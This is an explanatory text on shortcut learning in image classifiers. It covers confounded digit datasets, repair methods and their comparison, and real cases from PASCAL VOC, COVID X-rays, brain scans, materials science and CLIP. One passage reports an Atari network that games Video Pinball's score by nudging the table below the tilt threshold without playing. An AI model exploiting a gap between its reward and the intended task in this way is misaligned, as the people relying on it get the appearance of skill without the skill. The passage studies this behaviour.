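The method works only if the network has learned something better than the marker. The digit network had seen many unmarked 8s in training, so it could recognize an 8 by its shape. A network that relied only on the crosses in Confounded MNIST would have little left to classify with after pruning. The clean images must also be varied, because the method can't distinguish a false cue from a valid feature that is missing from them. If none of the clean 7s had a bar through it, pruning might weaken the units that detect the bar.

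### Training for the worst group

If some training images break the correlation, the user can give them more influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) divides the images into groups by class and marker, and minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

minimize over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss on g.

In practice, each group has a weight that grows when the group's loss is high.

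Confounded MNIST has 100 possible groups, one for each combination of ten digits and ten cross positions. Only ten occur in training, because each digit appears only with its own cross. A model that reads only the cross has almost no loss on any of these ten groups, including the worst. It would fail on the other 90, but they have no training images, so they don't affect the loss.

A few conflicting images may not be enough, because a large network can memorize them. Most of the uncorrected networks in Delzer and Bender's experiments classified every training image correctly, including the eight images in each rare group. One of them classified only 1% of new images from its worst group correctly. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, changing the groups' weights has little effect. Group DRO therefore relies on strong weight decay and early stopping to prevent memorization.

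### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses the same group labels to build a small set with equal numbers of images from each group, then retrains only the model's last layer on that set. According to Delzer and Bender, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data was enough to give results similar to Group DRO's in the original experiments.

When retraining only the last layer works, it shows that the network had already learned the intended feature in a form that a linear classifier could use, but gave it too little weight in the answer. A failed neutral-place test leaves this possibility open, and a builder could check it by retraining the last layer on digits with crosses in random places.

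With MNIST, the check needs a network with random weights as a control. A linear classifier can identify roughly nine in ten digits directly from the pixels, so even a random network may pass on enough information for its last layer to do well. Only an improvement over that control would be evidence that training on marked digits had produced useful digit features.

### Comparing several training sets

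Users who can't label the groups may still have several training sets, called environments, in which the marker's reliability differs. The cross might indicate the correct digit in 95% of the images from one source and 70% of those from another. Invariant learning penalizes a model for using features whose relation to the label changes between environments. If the cross is always correct, it seems as stable as the digit, so the penalty can't distinguish them.

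Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyze how strongly a model uses a feature after training with such a penalty. In their simplest model, the feature passes through two weights in a row, and its final strength β is their product:

|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Here a measures how well the feature predicts the label, γ how much its behavior varies between environments, μ the weight decay, and m the curvature of the loss. λ₂ sets the strength of a penalty on one of the weights, and λ₄ sets the strength of a penalty on the product of the weights.

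Suppose the cross predicts the label better in training (a = 0.9) but varies a lot between environments (γ = 1), while the digit predicts it less well (a = 0.6) and varies little (γ = 0.05). With μ = 0.1 and m = 1, the final strengths are:

| Penalty | Strength of the cross | Strength of the digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| λ₂ = 10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| λ₂ = 100 | 0 | 0 |
| λ₄ = 10 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
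| λ₄ = 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The λ₂ penalty removes the cross once λ₂ reaches 8, but at 70 it also removes the digit. The λ₄ penalty weakens both features but removes neither. If γ were zero for the cross, neither penalty would affect it.

Wang and colleagues use this difference to sort existing methods. Some methods that match the features' averages across environments behave like the λ₂ penalty. V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, behaves mostly like the λ₄ penalty. Group DRO reduces reliance on the shortcut at low strengths, but the reduction may then level off before the reliance is gone.

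The predicted patterns also appeared in small neural networks, and the researchers extended their experiments to MNIST. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties damaged the stable features sooner, probably because chance differences between small samples made those features seem to vary. Wang and colleagues add that a finite number of environments isn't enough to determine how sensitive each feature is. The user still has to assume which differences matter.

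### Having a person judge altered images

Bender and colleagues used their counterfactual explanations to repair the network, in a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). The generative model alters a training image to change the network's answer, and then a teacher, normally a human expert, labels the new image.

Suppose the generative model changes an image of a 3 so that the network classifies it as a 7. If the model moved the cross and left the strokes unchanged, the teacher will still label the image a 3, and the method adds it to the training set with that label. If the strokes now form a 7, the teacher agrees with the network, and the method discards the image. The network then trains on the enlarged set. As the network improves, the teacher should agree with it on a larger share of the altered images, so the user can measure progress without group labels.

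CFKD creates the conflicting images that the training set lacks, so it can work even when the correlation is perfect. Delzer and Bender note that none of the other methods in their comparison can be used then. However, CFKD's generative model is also trained on the confounded images. To repair a network trained on Confounded MNIST, it would have to produce combinations of digit and cross that were absent from its training images. The number of possible changes is another difficulty, since ten digits give 90 pairs of starting and target classes.

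### How the repairs compare when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender tested five repairs on the same faulty ResNet-18 networks. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the marker agreed with the class in 98% of images, which left eight training and two validation images in each rare group. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was strongly linked to the marker.

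Their simplest dataset, Squares, has the same structure as a confounded digit set. The class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the false cue. In the other datasets, the false cues are the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, gender in a hair-color task, the tint of tissue images from different hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images, in percent. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

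| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Hair color, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
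| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine dataset versions. On the asymmetric tissue images, it lowered accuracy on the worst group, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. The identical scores on Follicles probably result from its small test set, which has only about a dozen images in the rarest group.

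On Squares, DFR retrained only the last layer and raised worst-group accuracy by just three points. CFKD reached 88.3%, even though Delzer and Bender limited it to the last layer too, so the frozen layers must have carried the information about the square's brightness that DFR needed. DFR had almost no error to learn from, because it had only 32 images and the network already classified all of them correctly.

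The comparison favors CFKD in some ways. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a teacher network they had trained on balanced data, and the other methods didn't receive that data. DFR had to reuse training images instead of images held back from the original training, and Group DRO started from a faulty network instead of training one from scratch as it normally does. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors.

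Choosing the settings was a problem for most methods. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a search over many settings can easily find one that gets both right by luck. For Follicles, which had somewhat more data, the chosen version of projective ClArC had an average accuracy of 76.6% across the groups. A different way of calculating the marker's direction would have given 81.1%, but this wasn't apparent from the validation images.

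Correct group labels are also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to create them by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy. The labels were almost perfect for Squares, but SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. For the symmetric Smiling images, only 20% of the labels in one rare group were right. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw most of the clusters by hand. They already knew what the marker was, but a user with an unexplained fault would not.

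### When another shortcut takes over

A network that can no longer use one marker may switch to another. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny colored images, and it normally checked whether the four corners matched. When they used a mask to penalize reliance on the corners, it checked whether three pixels in the top row had different colors. Both rules were valid for those images, but a penalty can also push a network from one false cue to another. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly masked the most influential pixels on Decoy MNIST, the network had partly returned to the grey squares by the last round.

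Erasing a marker can create a new one. If a builder covered each cross in Confounded MNIST with a grey patch, the patch would identify the digit just as the cross had. Schnake and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem with the Fourier and wavelet methods, where heatmaps of the retrained networks suggested that they were responding to distortions left by the removal. With DictXAI, the heatmaps no longer showed visible reliance on the watermark, although a faint trace of it remained in the images.

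Projection can fail similarly if the layers before it continue to train, because they may learn to represent the marker in a direction the projection doesn't remove. Delzer and Bender therefore froze those layers.

The data may have contained other false cues from the start. While looking for the hospital tint, Delzer and Bender found that some tissue images had a black bar across them, and in their symmetric dataset all of these showed healthy tissue. In the hair-color photographs, the heatmaps often clustered by background color instead of gender. The worst-group accuracies in the table wouldn't reveal a network that had switched to either cue, because Delzer and Bender defined the groups only by the marker they had chosen. Detecting such a switch would have required separate tests in which the black bar appeared on diseased tissue, or the backgrounds changed while the hair stayed the same.

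## Do the same failures occur in real data and in large models?

Models also learn shortcuts from data where nobody planted a marker. These accidental cues are messier than the cross. They usually appear in only some images, and a model that uses them has often also learned part of the intended task.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs of objects from 20 classes, including horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, a short piece of text in the corner. Researchers used the collection for almost a decade before anyone noticed that the tags were correlated with the horse class.

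Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on these photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses small patches of an image into one long list of numbers for a simple classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on other images, then trained further (fine-tuned) on PASCAL VOC.

Both models recognized horses very well on the standard test set. But for some pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector model's heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was.

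The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures. This greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's evidence for "horse", and in their main example the model no longer recognized the horse. The deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher-vector model had classified correctly, the model's answer switched from "car" to "horse", even though the car was still in full view.

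A test without tags would have made the fault look minor. Removing the tags can affect only the tagged fifth of the horse pictures, so the share of horses the model finds could fall by at most about 20 percentage points, or one point when averaged over all 20 classes. Pasting the tag onto pictures of other things could cause errors in every class.

The researchers sorted the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps for horses with spectral relevance analysis and found four strategies. The model detected a horse and rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, or the setting of horse riding, such as wooden hurdles. The hurdles are also a spurious feature if the task is to recognize horses, but they correlate with horses outside this collection too, whereas the tags correlate with horses only because of how the collection was put together.

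The deep network may have ignored the tag because of its pretraining, its design or both, and this comparison can't show which. Pretraining alone isn't reliable protection, since Malhotra and colleagues' pretrained networks came to depend on a single pixel when every training image contained it. In PASCAL VOC, however, four-fifths of the horses had no tag, so a network had to learn another way to recognize them.

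The deep network also had a Clever Hans fault, because it recognized aeroplanes partly by the blue padding that the researchers had added themselves. Even careful data preparation can therefore introduce a marker.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a related fault in a network that played the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. It never used the flippers, but kept the ball running over a scoring switch indefinitely by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. The network exploited a gap between the game's score and the skill the score was supposed to measure, rather than a false cue that accompanied a label. The same strategy would probably fail on a real machine, which tilts after a few strong movements.

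### X-rays from two collections

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals or archives, and the source of an image can then reveal the diagnosis. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* recreated a situation from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. The researchers merged 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a newer GitHub collection drawn from many sources. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so none shows COVID-19.

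The researchers used PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on a very large collection of X-ray scans without labels for any particular task. PubMedCLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers then trained a small classifier to detect COVID-19 from these representations instead of from the raw pixels.

The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on images with and without COVID-19. But its performance depended heavily on the source:

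| Test images | Result |
|---|---|
| Both collections | 88.6% balanced accuracy |
| NIH | All correct |
| GitHub | 75.2% balanced accuracy |
| GitHub, without COVID-19 | 40% wrongly classified as COVID-19 |

The last two rows imply that the classifier detected about 90% of the GitHub images that showed COVID-19, since 2 × 75.2 − 60 = 90.4. A classifier that relied only on the source would have called every GitHub image positive and scored a balanced accuracy of 50% on them. This one had therefore learned something beyond the source, but it raised too many false alarms to be useful for diagnosis, which someone looking only at the overall score could have missed.

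To find out what PubMedCLIP responded to, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. BiLRP takes two images that a model represents as similar and divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. In the examples of COVID-positive pairs, the similarity came largely from text-like annotations on the X-rays. If images without COVID-19 in the GitHub collection have similar annotations, that would explain the false alarms.

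The two collections also differ in age, equipment and patients, and any of these could contribute. The scores by source show that the classifier is unreliable, but only the heatmaps suggest that text is the reason. Erasing the annotations and running the classifier again would test this more directly, as moving the cross does for digits.

### Brain scans and skull stripping

A marker can also come from software that prepares the images. Researchers often use a program to remove the skull and other non-brain tissue from brain scans, a step called skull stripping. *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this step leaves traces that help a network recognize Alzheimer's disease.

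The researchers used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from the widely used Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative dataset, selecting 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Because there were several scans of each person, a network could do well by recognizing individuals, so the researchers kept all of a person's scans in the same training, validation or test set.

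The scans show grey and white matter in different shades, and changes in this contrast might be a sign of the disease. To test whether the networks needed the contrast, Tinauer and colleagues reduced each scan to pure black and white. They tried three brightness thresholds, with and without skull stripping, and trained new networks on each version. Each figure below is the average accuracy over up to 30 training runs, with a standard deviation across runs of about four or five points.

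| Shades in the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

After the skull was stripped from the images, removing the shades of grey made little difference. The heatmaps also concentrated on the boundary of the brain tissue. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on the brain's volume and shape, together with features introduced by skull stripping. They call this a previously undiscovered Clever Hans effect.

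The evidence supports part of that conclusion. A network can reach about 80% without any grey-white texture, so a high score on these scans is not evidence that it has learned to use the texture. But the black-and-white networks were trained on black-and-white scans, so their scores show that the outline is sufficient and don't prove that a network trained on the original scans ignores the greys.

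The evidence for a false cue is weaker. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a network that classifies scans by the brain's outline may be using a legitimate sign. The outline would be misleading only if the software drew it differently for patients and healthy people for reasons other than brain shape.

Skull stripping only removes material, yet it raised the networks' accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. The gain could come from such a trace, but the procedure may simply have removed distractions. A high threshold without skull stripping raised accuracy to 78.0%, about two-thirds of the gain from skull stripping.

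The outline of a stripped brain depends on both the software and the brain, which makes their effects hard to separate. Confounded MNIST avoids this problem because the builder can move the cross without changing the digit. For the brain scans, one way to separate the effects would be to strip the same test scans with a different program and see whether the networks' answers changed. If they did, the networks would be depending on more than the anatomy.

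### Noise and authorship in materials science

Two recent cases come from materials research. X-rays passing through a crystal emerge most strongly at certain angles. These peaks, called Bragg reflections, depend on how the atoms are arranged, so scientists can use the resulting pattern, a diffractogram, to measure how much of each crystal structure a metal contains.

Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a study by Redad Mehdi and others at Case Western Reserve University, published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. They trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy. Both were highly accurate on conventional tests. Robustness tests and attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a network weighs most heavily, showed that one relied on the Bragg reflections and the other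 on background texture and pixel noise.

The network that relied on noise was pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, while the other was also pretrained on simulated diffractograms. Both were then trained on the same 250 experimental diffractograms.

A likely explanation is that 250 examples were too few to teach a network previously trained only on photographs to use the peaks. Simulation can supply far more diffractograms, and in them the proportions of the two structures determine the peaks by design. If the simulated images lacked the accidental noise of the real ones, the network also could not have learned that noise at this stage. Adding such images is the opposite of confounding a dataset, because they favor the intended feature.

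*Clever Materials* looks for a cue outside the material itself. Researchers tend to specialize, so a description of a material may reveal who made it, when, and in which journal they published it. Any of these may correlate with the property a model is supposed to predict, so the model could do well by recognizing the research group without learning how a material's structure determines its properties.

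To test for this, *Clever Materials* (2026) uses one model to predict the authors, journal and year from the description. A second model, called a proxy, then predicts the property from those guesses alone. Suppose the ordinary model explains 80% of the variation in a property and the proxy explains 75%. The ordinary model's score would then be poor evidence that it had learned any chemistry, because the guessed authors, journal and year predict the property almost as well.

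The proxy test resembles showing a network the cross with no digit, but it tests the dataset instead of a finished model. A successful proxy shows that a shortcut is available, but the ordinary model may not use it. The proxy test is useful when the cue can't be changed, as when the cue is who discovered a material.

### A detector that fails when the images improve

Some models never see a label that a marker could match. In factories, programs for anomaly detection often learn only from images of good products, then flag anything that looks too different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* studied a simple detector of this kind on pictures of manufactured goods such as bottles, pills and toothbrushes. For a new image x and the stored images u of good products, the detector's anomaly score is

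f(x) = softmin over j of ‖x − uⱼ‖²,

which is roughly the squared distance to the most similar good product. The distance adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

The detector worked well in five of the dataset's 15 product categories. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.92 out of 1. Heatmaps showed that most of the anomaly score came from the real defects, but a substantial part came from unrelated fine detail in the background.

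The researchers then changed the method for shrinking images before detection. The new method improved image quality by smoothing out fine detail that would otherwise cause distortions. The F1 score nevertheless fell to 0.80, and the share of defective products the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

A made-up example shows how better images can have this effect. Suppose background detail adds 30 to every product's score and a defect adds another 20. Good products then score 30 and defective ones 50, so the factory sets the alarm at 40. If smoother images cut the background's contribution to 5, a defective product scores only 25 and passes inspection.

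How the detector measures distance also matters. For example, an image might have one defective pixel that differs by 10 from the nearest good product, and 100 background pixels that each differ by 1.

| How the detector adds up the differences | From the defect | From the background | Defect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Squares | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Fourth powers | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

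The real detector followed this pattern. It lost even more accuracy with absolute values and was more robust with fourth powers. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a deep network, also did noticeably worse after the change, even though it has several protections built in.

Calling this a Clever Hans effect stretches the term, because the background in the made-up example adds the same amount to good and defective products and so doesn't help tell them apart. But the detector relied on something irrelevant that was the same in all the original images, so, as with the marked digits, a test set prepared in the same way could not expose the fault.

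### Whether scale and pretraining solve the problem

Many people now build on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. A fault in a foundation model may pass to every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* therefore tested three general-purpose image models: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' representations to tell apart eight kinds of truck, or 16 kinds of fish, in ImageNet images.

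For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's representation relied on a logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. For the fish, which often appear in photographs with people, all three models responded mostly to the people, in CLIP's case to their faces, and hardly to the fish.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on images where these cues no longer helped.

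| Model and task | Original test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | 80.5%, logo on every picture |
| SimCLR, fish | 82.2% | 78.6%, only pictures with people, classes rebalanced |
| Barlow Twins, fish | 83.1% | 75.6%, only pictures with people, classes rebalanced |

The formula for random markers gives a rough idea of how often the logo determined CLIP's answer. With eight equally common classes, following the logo is right one time in eight, so

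q = (0.850 − 0.805) / (0.850 − 0.125) ≈ 0.06.

By this estimate, the logo determined about 6% of the answers, compared with about 85% for color in ColorMNIST if its test colors were random. Most of the time, CLIP's classifier clearly recognized garbage trucks without relying on the logo. The losses for fish are harder to convert into such an estimate, because the researchers changed which pictures were in the test instead of editing them, and pictures of people holding fish may be harder to classify for other reasons. A baseline model trained with labels was generally more stable across the original and changed tests.

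The models probably rely on different features because of what their pretraining rewards. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to different crops of the same photograph. If a person stands in the middle holding a fish, most crops will include part of the person, and recognizing the person is enough to match the crops. CLIP learns to match pictures with their accompanying text, so logos, lettering and faces are often useful. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* concludes that the training method is a major source of these faults and that they can persist even with vast amounts of data.

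In the planted-marker experiments of Hermann and colleagues, Hidayat, and Malhotra and colleagues, larger networks sometimes relied more on the false cue and sometimes slightly less. When the correlation is perfect, a larger network still lacks information about which feature the builder wants it to use. Pretraining can provide some, because a model that has already seen millions of ordinary digits might represent their shapes well enough to use them from the start. But pretraining can also make a model better at detecting the false cue. CLIP could use the logo partly because it was good at recognizing text, and an even more capable model might notice cues that a small network would miss.

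Confounded labels are consistent with reading either the digit or the cross, but a user can tell a model that accepts instructions to name the handwritten digit and ignore the cross. Fine-tuning on confounded data may remove this advantage. If the cross matches the label in every fine-tuning example, a model that ignores the instruction and reads the cross can fit the labels as well as one that follows the instruction.

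The same risk exists with text. Suppose a company trains a language model to separate complaints from orders, and all the complaints in its data came through a web form that adds a standard footer. The model might learn to detect the footer. To find out, the company could add the footer to orders and remove it from complaints, then count how often the model labels the orders as complaints and the complaints as orders.

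Well-composed photographs may hide a model's reliance on background. Photographers tend to make the subject large and place it near the middle, and networks tend to favor features that cover more of the image. A model might therefore recognize a large dog by its body but use the grass or snow around it when the dog is small or near the edge. An average score over mostly well-composed pictures would reveal little of this reliance, so a tester should vary the object's size and position as well as its background.

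CLIP dates from 2021, and today's multimodal models are much larger and often follow instructions. Its modest losses are a poor guide to how those models would perform, but they show that training on a huge, varied set of images doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore a logo.

### Are marked digits too easy?

Confounded MNIST differs from all these cases in ways that might make it a poor guide to them. It has one known, visible marker that predicts the label perfectly, and the network is usually small and has no pretraining. A critic could argue that failure is almost inevitable under these conditions and is weak evidence about serious applications.

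The perfect correlation between marker and label matters much more than the network's size or lack of pretraining. Malhotra and colleagues obtained similar failures with large pretrained networks and photographs, but leaving the pixel out of a tenth of the training photographs restored most of the accuracy on photographs without it. The source tag was on only a fifth of the horse pictures, and the models in this section that relied on accidental cues usually kept much of their accuracy without them. Real shortcuts therefore don't always cause the near-total failure seen with digits.

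Marked digits are also a poor test of how hard it is to discover an unknown cue, because the builder of Confounded MNIST knows where to look. The tags in PASCAL VOC went unnoticed for almost a decade even though anyone could see them.

On the other hand, because the digits are simple, researchers can identify the cause of a failure. They can move the cross without altering the digit, and by comparing the tested network with a control network, they can trace the failure to what the tested network learned about the crosses. The Alzheimer's study can't support such a firm conclusion, because a change in the outline may reflect the disease, the software or both. In the COVID-19 X-rays, the source of an image is tied to its age, the equipment and the annotations.

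Builders of such datasets can define a simple cue exactly, such as a white cross, but it is also easy for people to spot and for networks to learn. A subtle cue, such as a slight difference in how software outlines a brain, is more like the cues that cause problems in practice, but it is harder to isolate, alter and check.

Some experiments combine the two by planting a known marker in real images. For example, Adebayo et al. and Sun et al. added hospital tags to X-rays. The images and the medical task are realistic, and the researchers can still add or remove the tag.

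Spawrious goes further by making the cue itself realistic. Its images, generated by a text-to-image model, show dogs of different breeds in front of natural backgrounds such as beaches and snow. Breeds are paired with particular backgrounds in training, and the pairings change in the test. Beaches vary from image to image, so a network can't rely on a few fixed pixels as it can with the cross. In some versions of the benchmark, a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds, so the background narrows down the breed but doesn't determine it.

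The added realism reduces control over the images. The builder can ask the image generator for a corgi on snow instead of sand, but the new picture will show a different corgi, perhaps in a different pose and light. Any of these changes could cause a wrong answer on that picture, so the experimenter has to estimate the effect of the background from averages over many images. With a marked digit, the experimenter can move the cross on a single 3 and see whether the answer changes.
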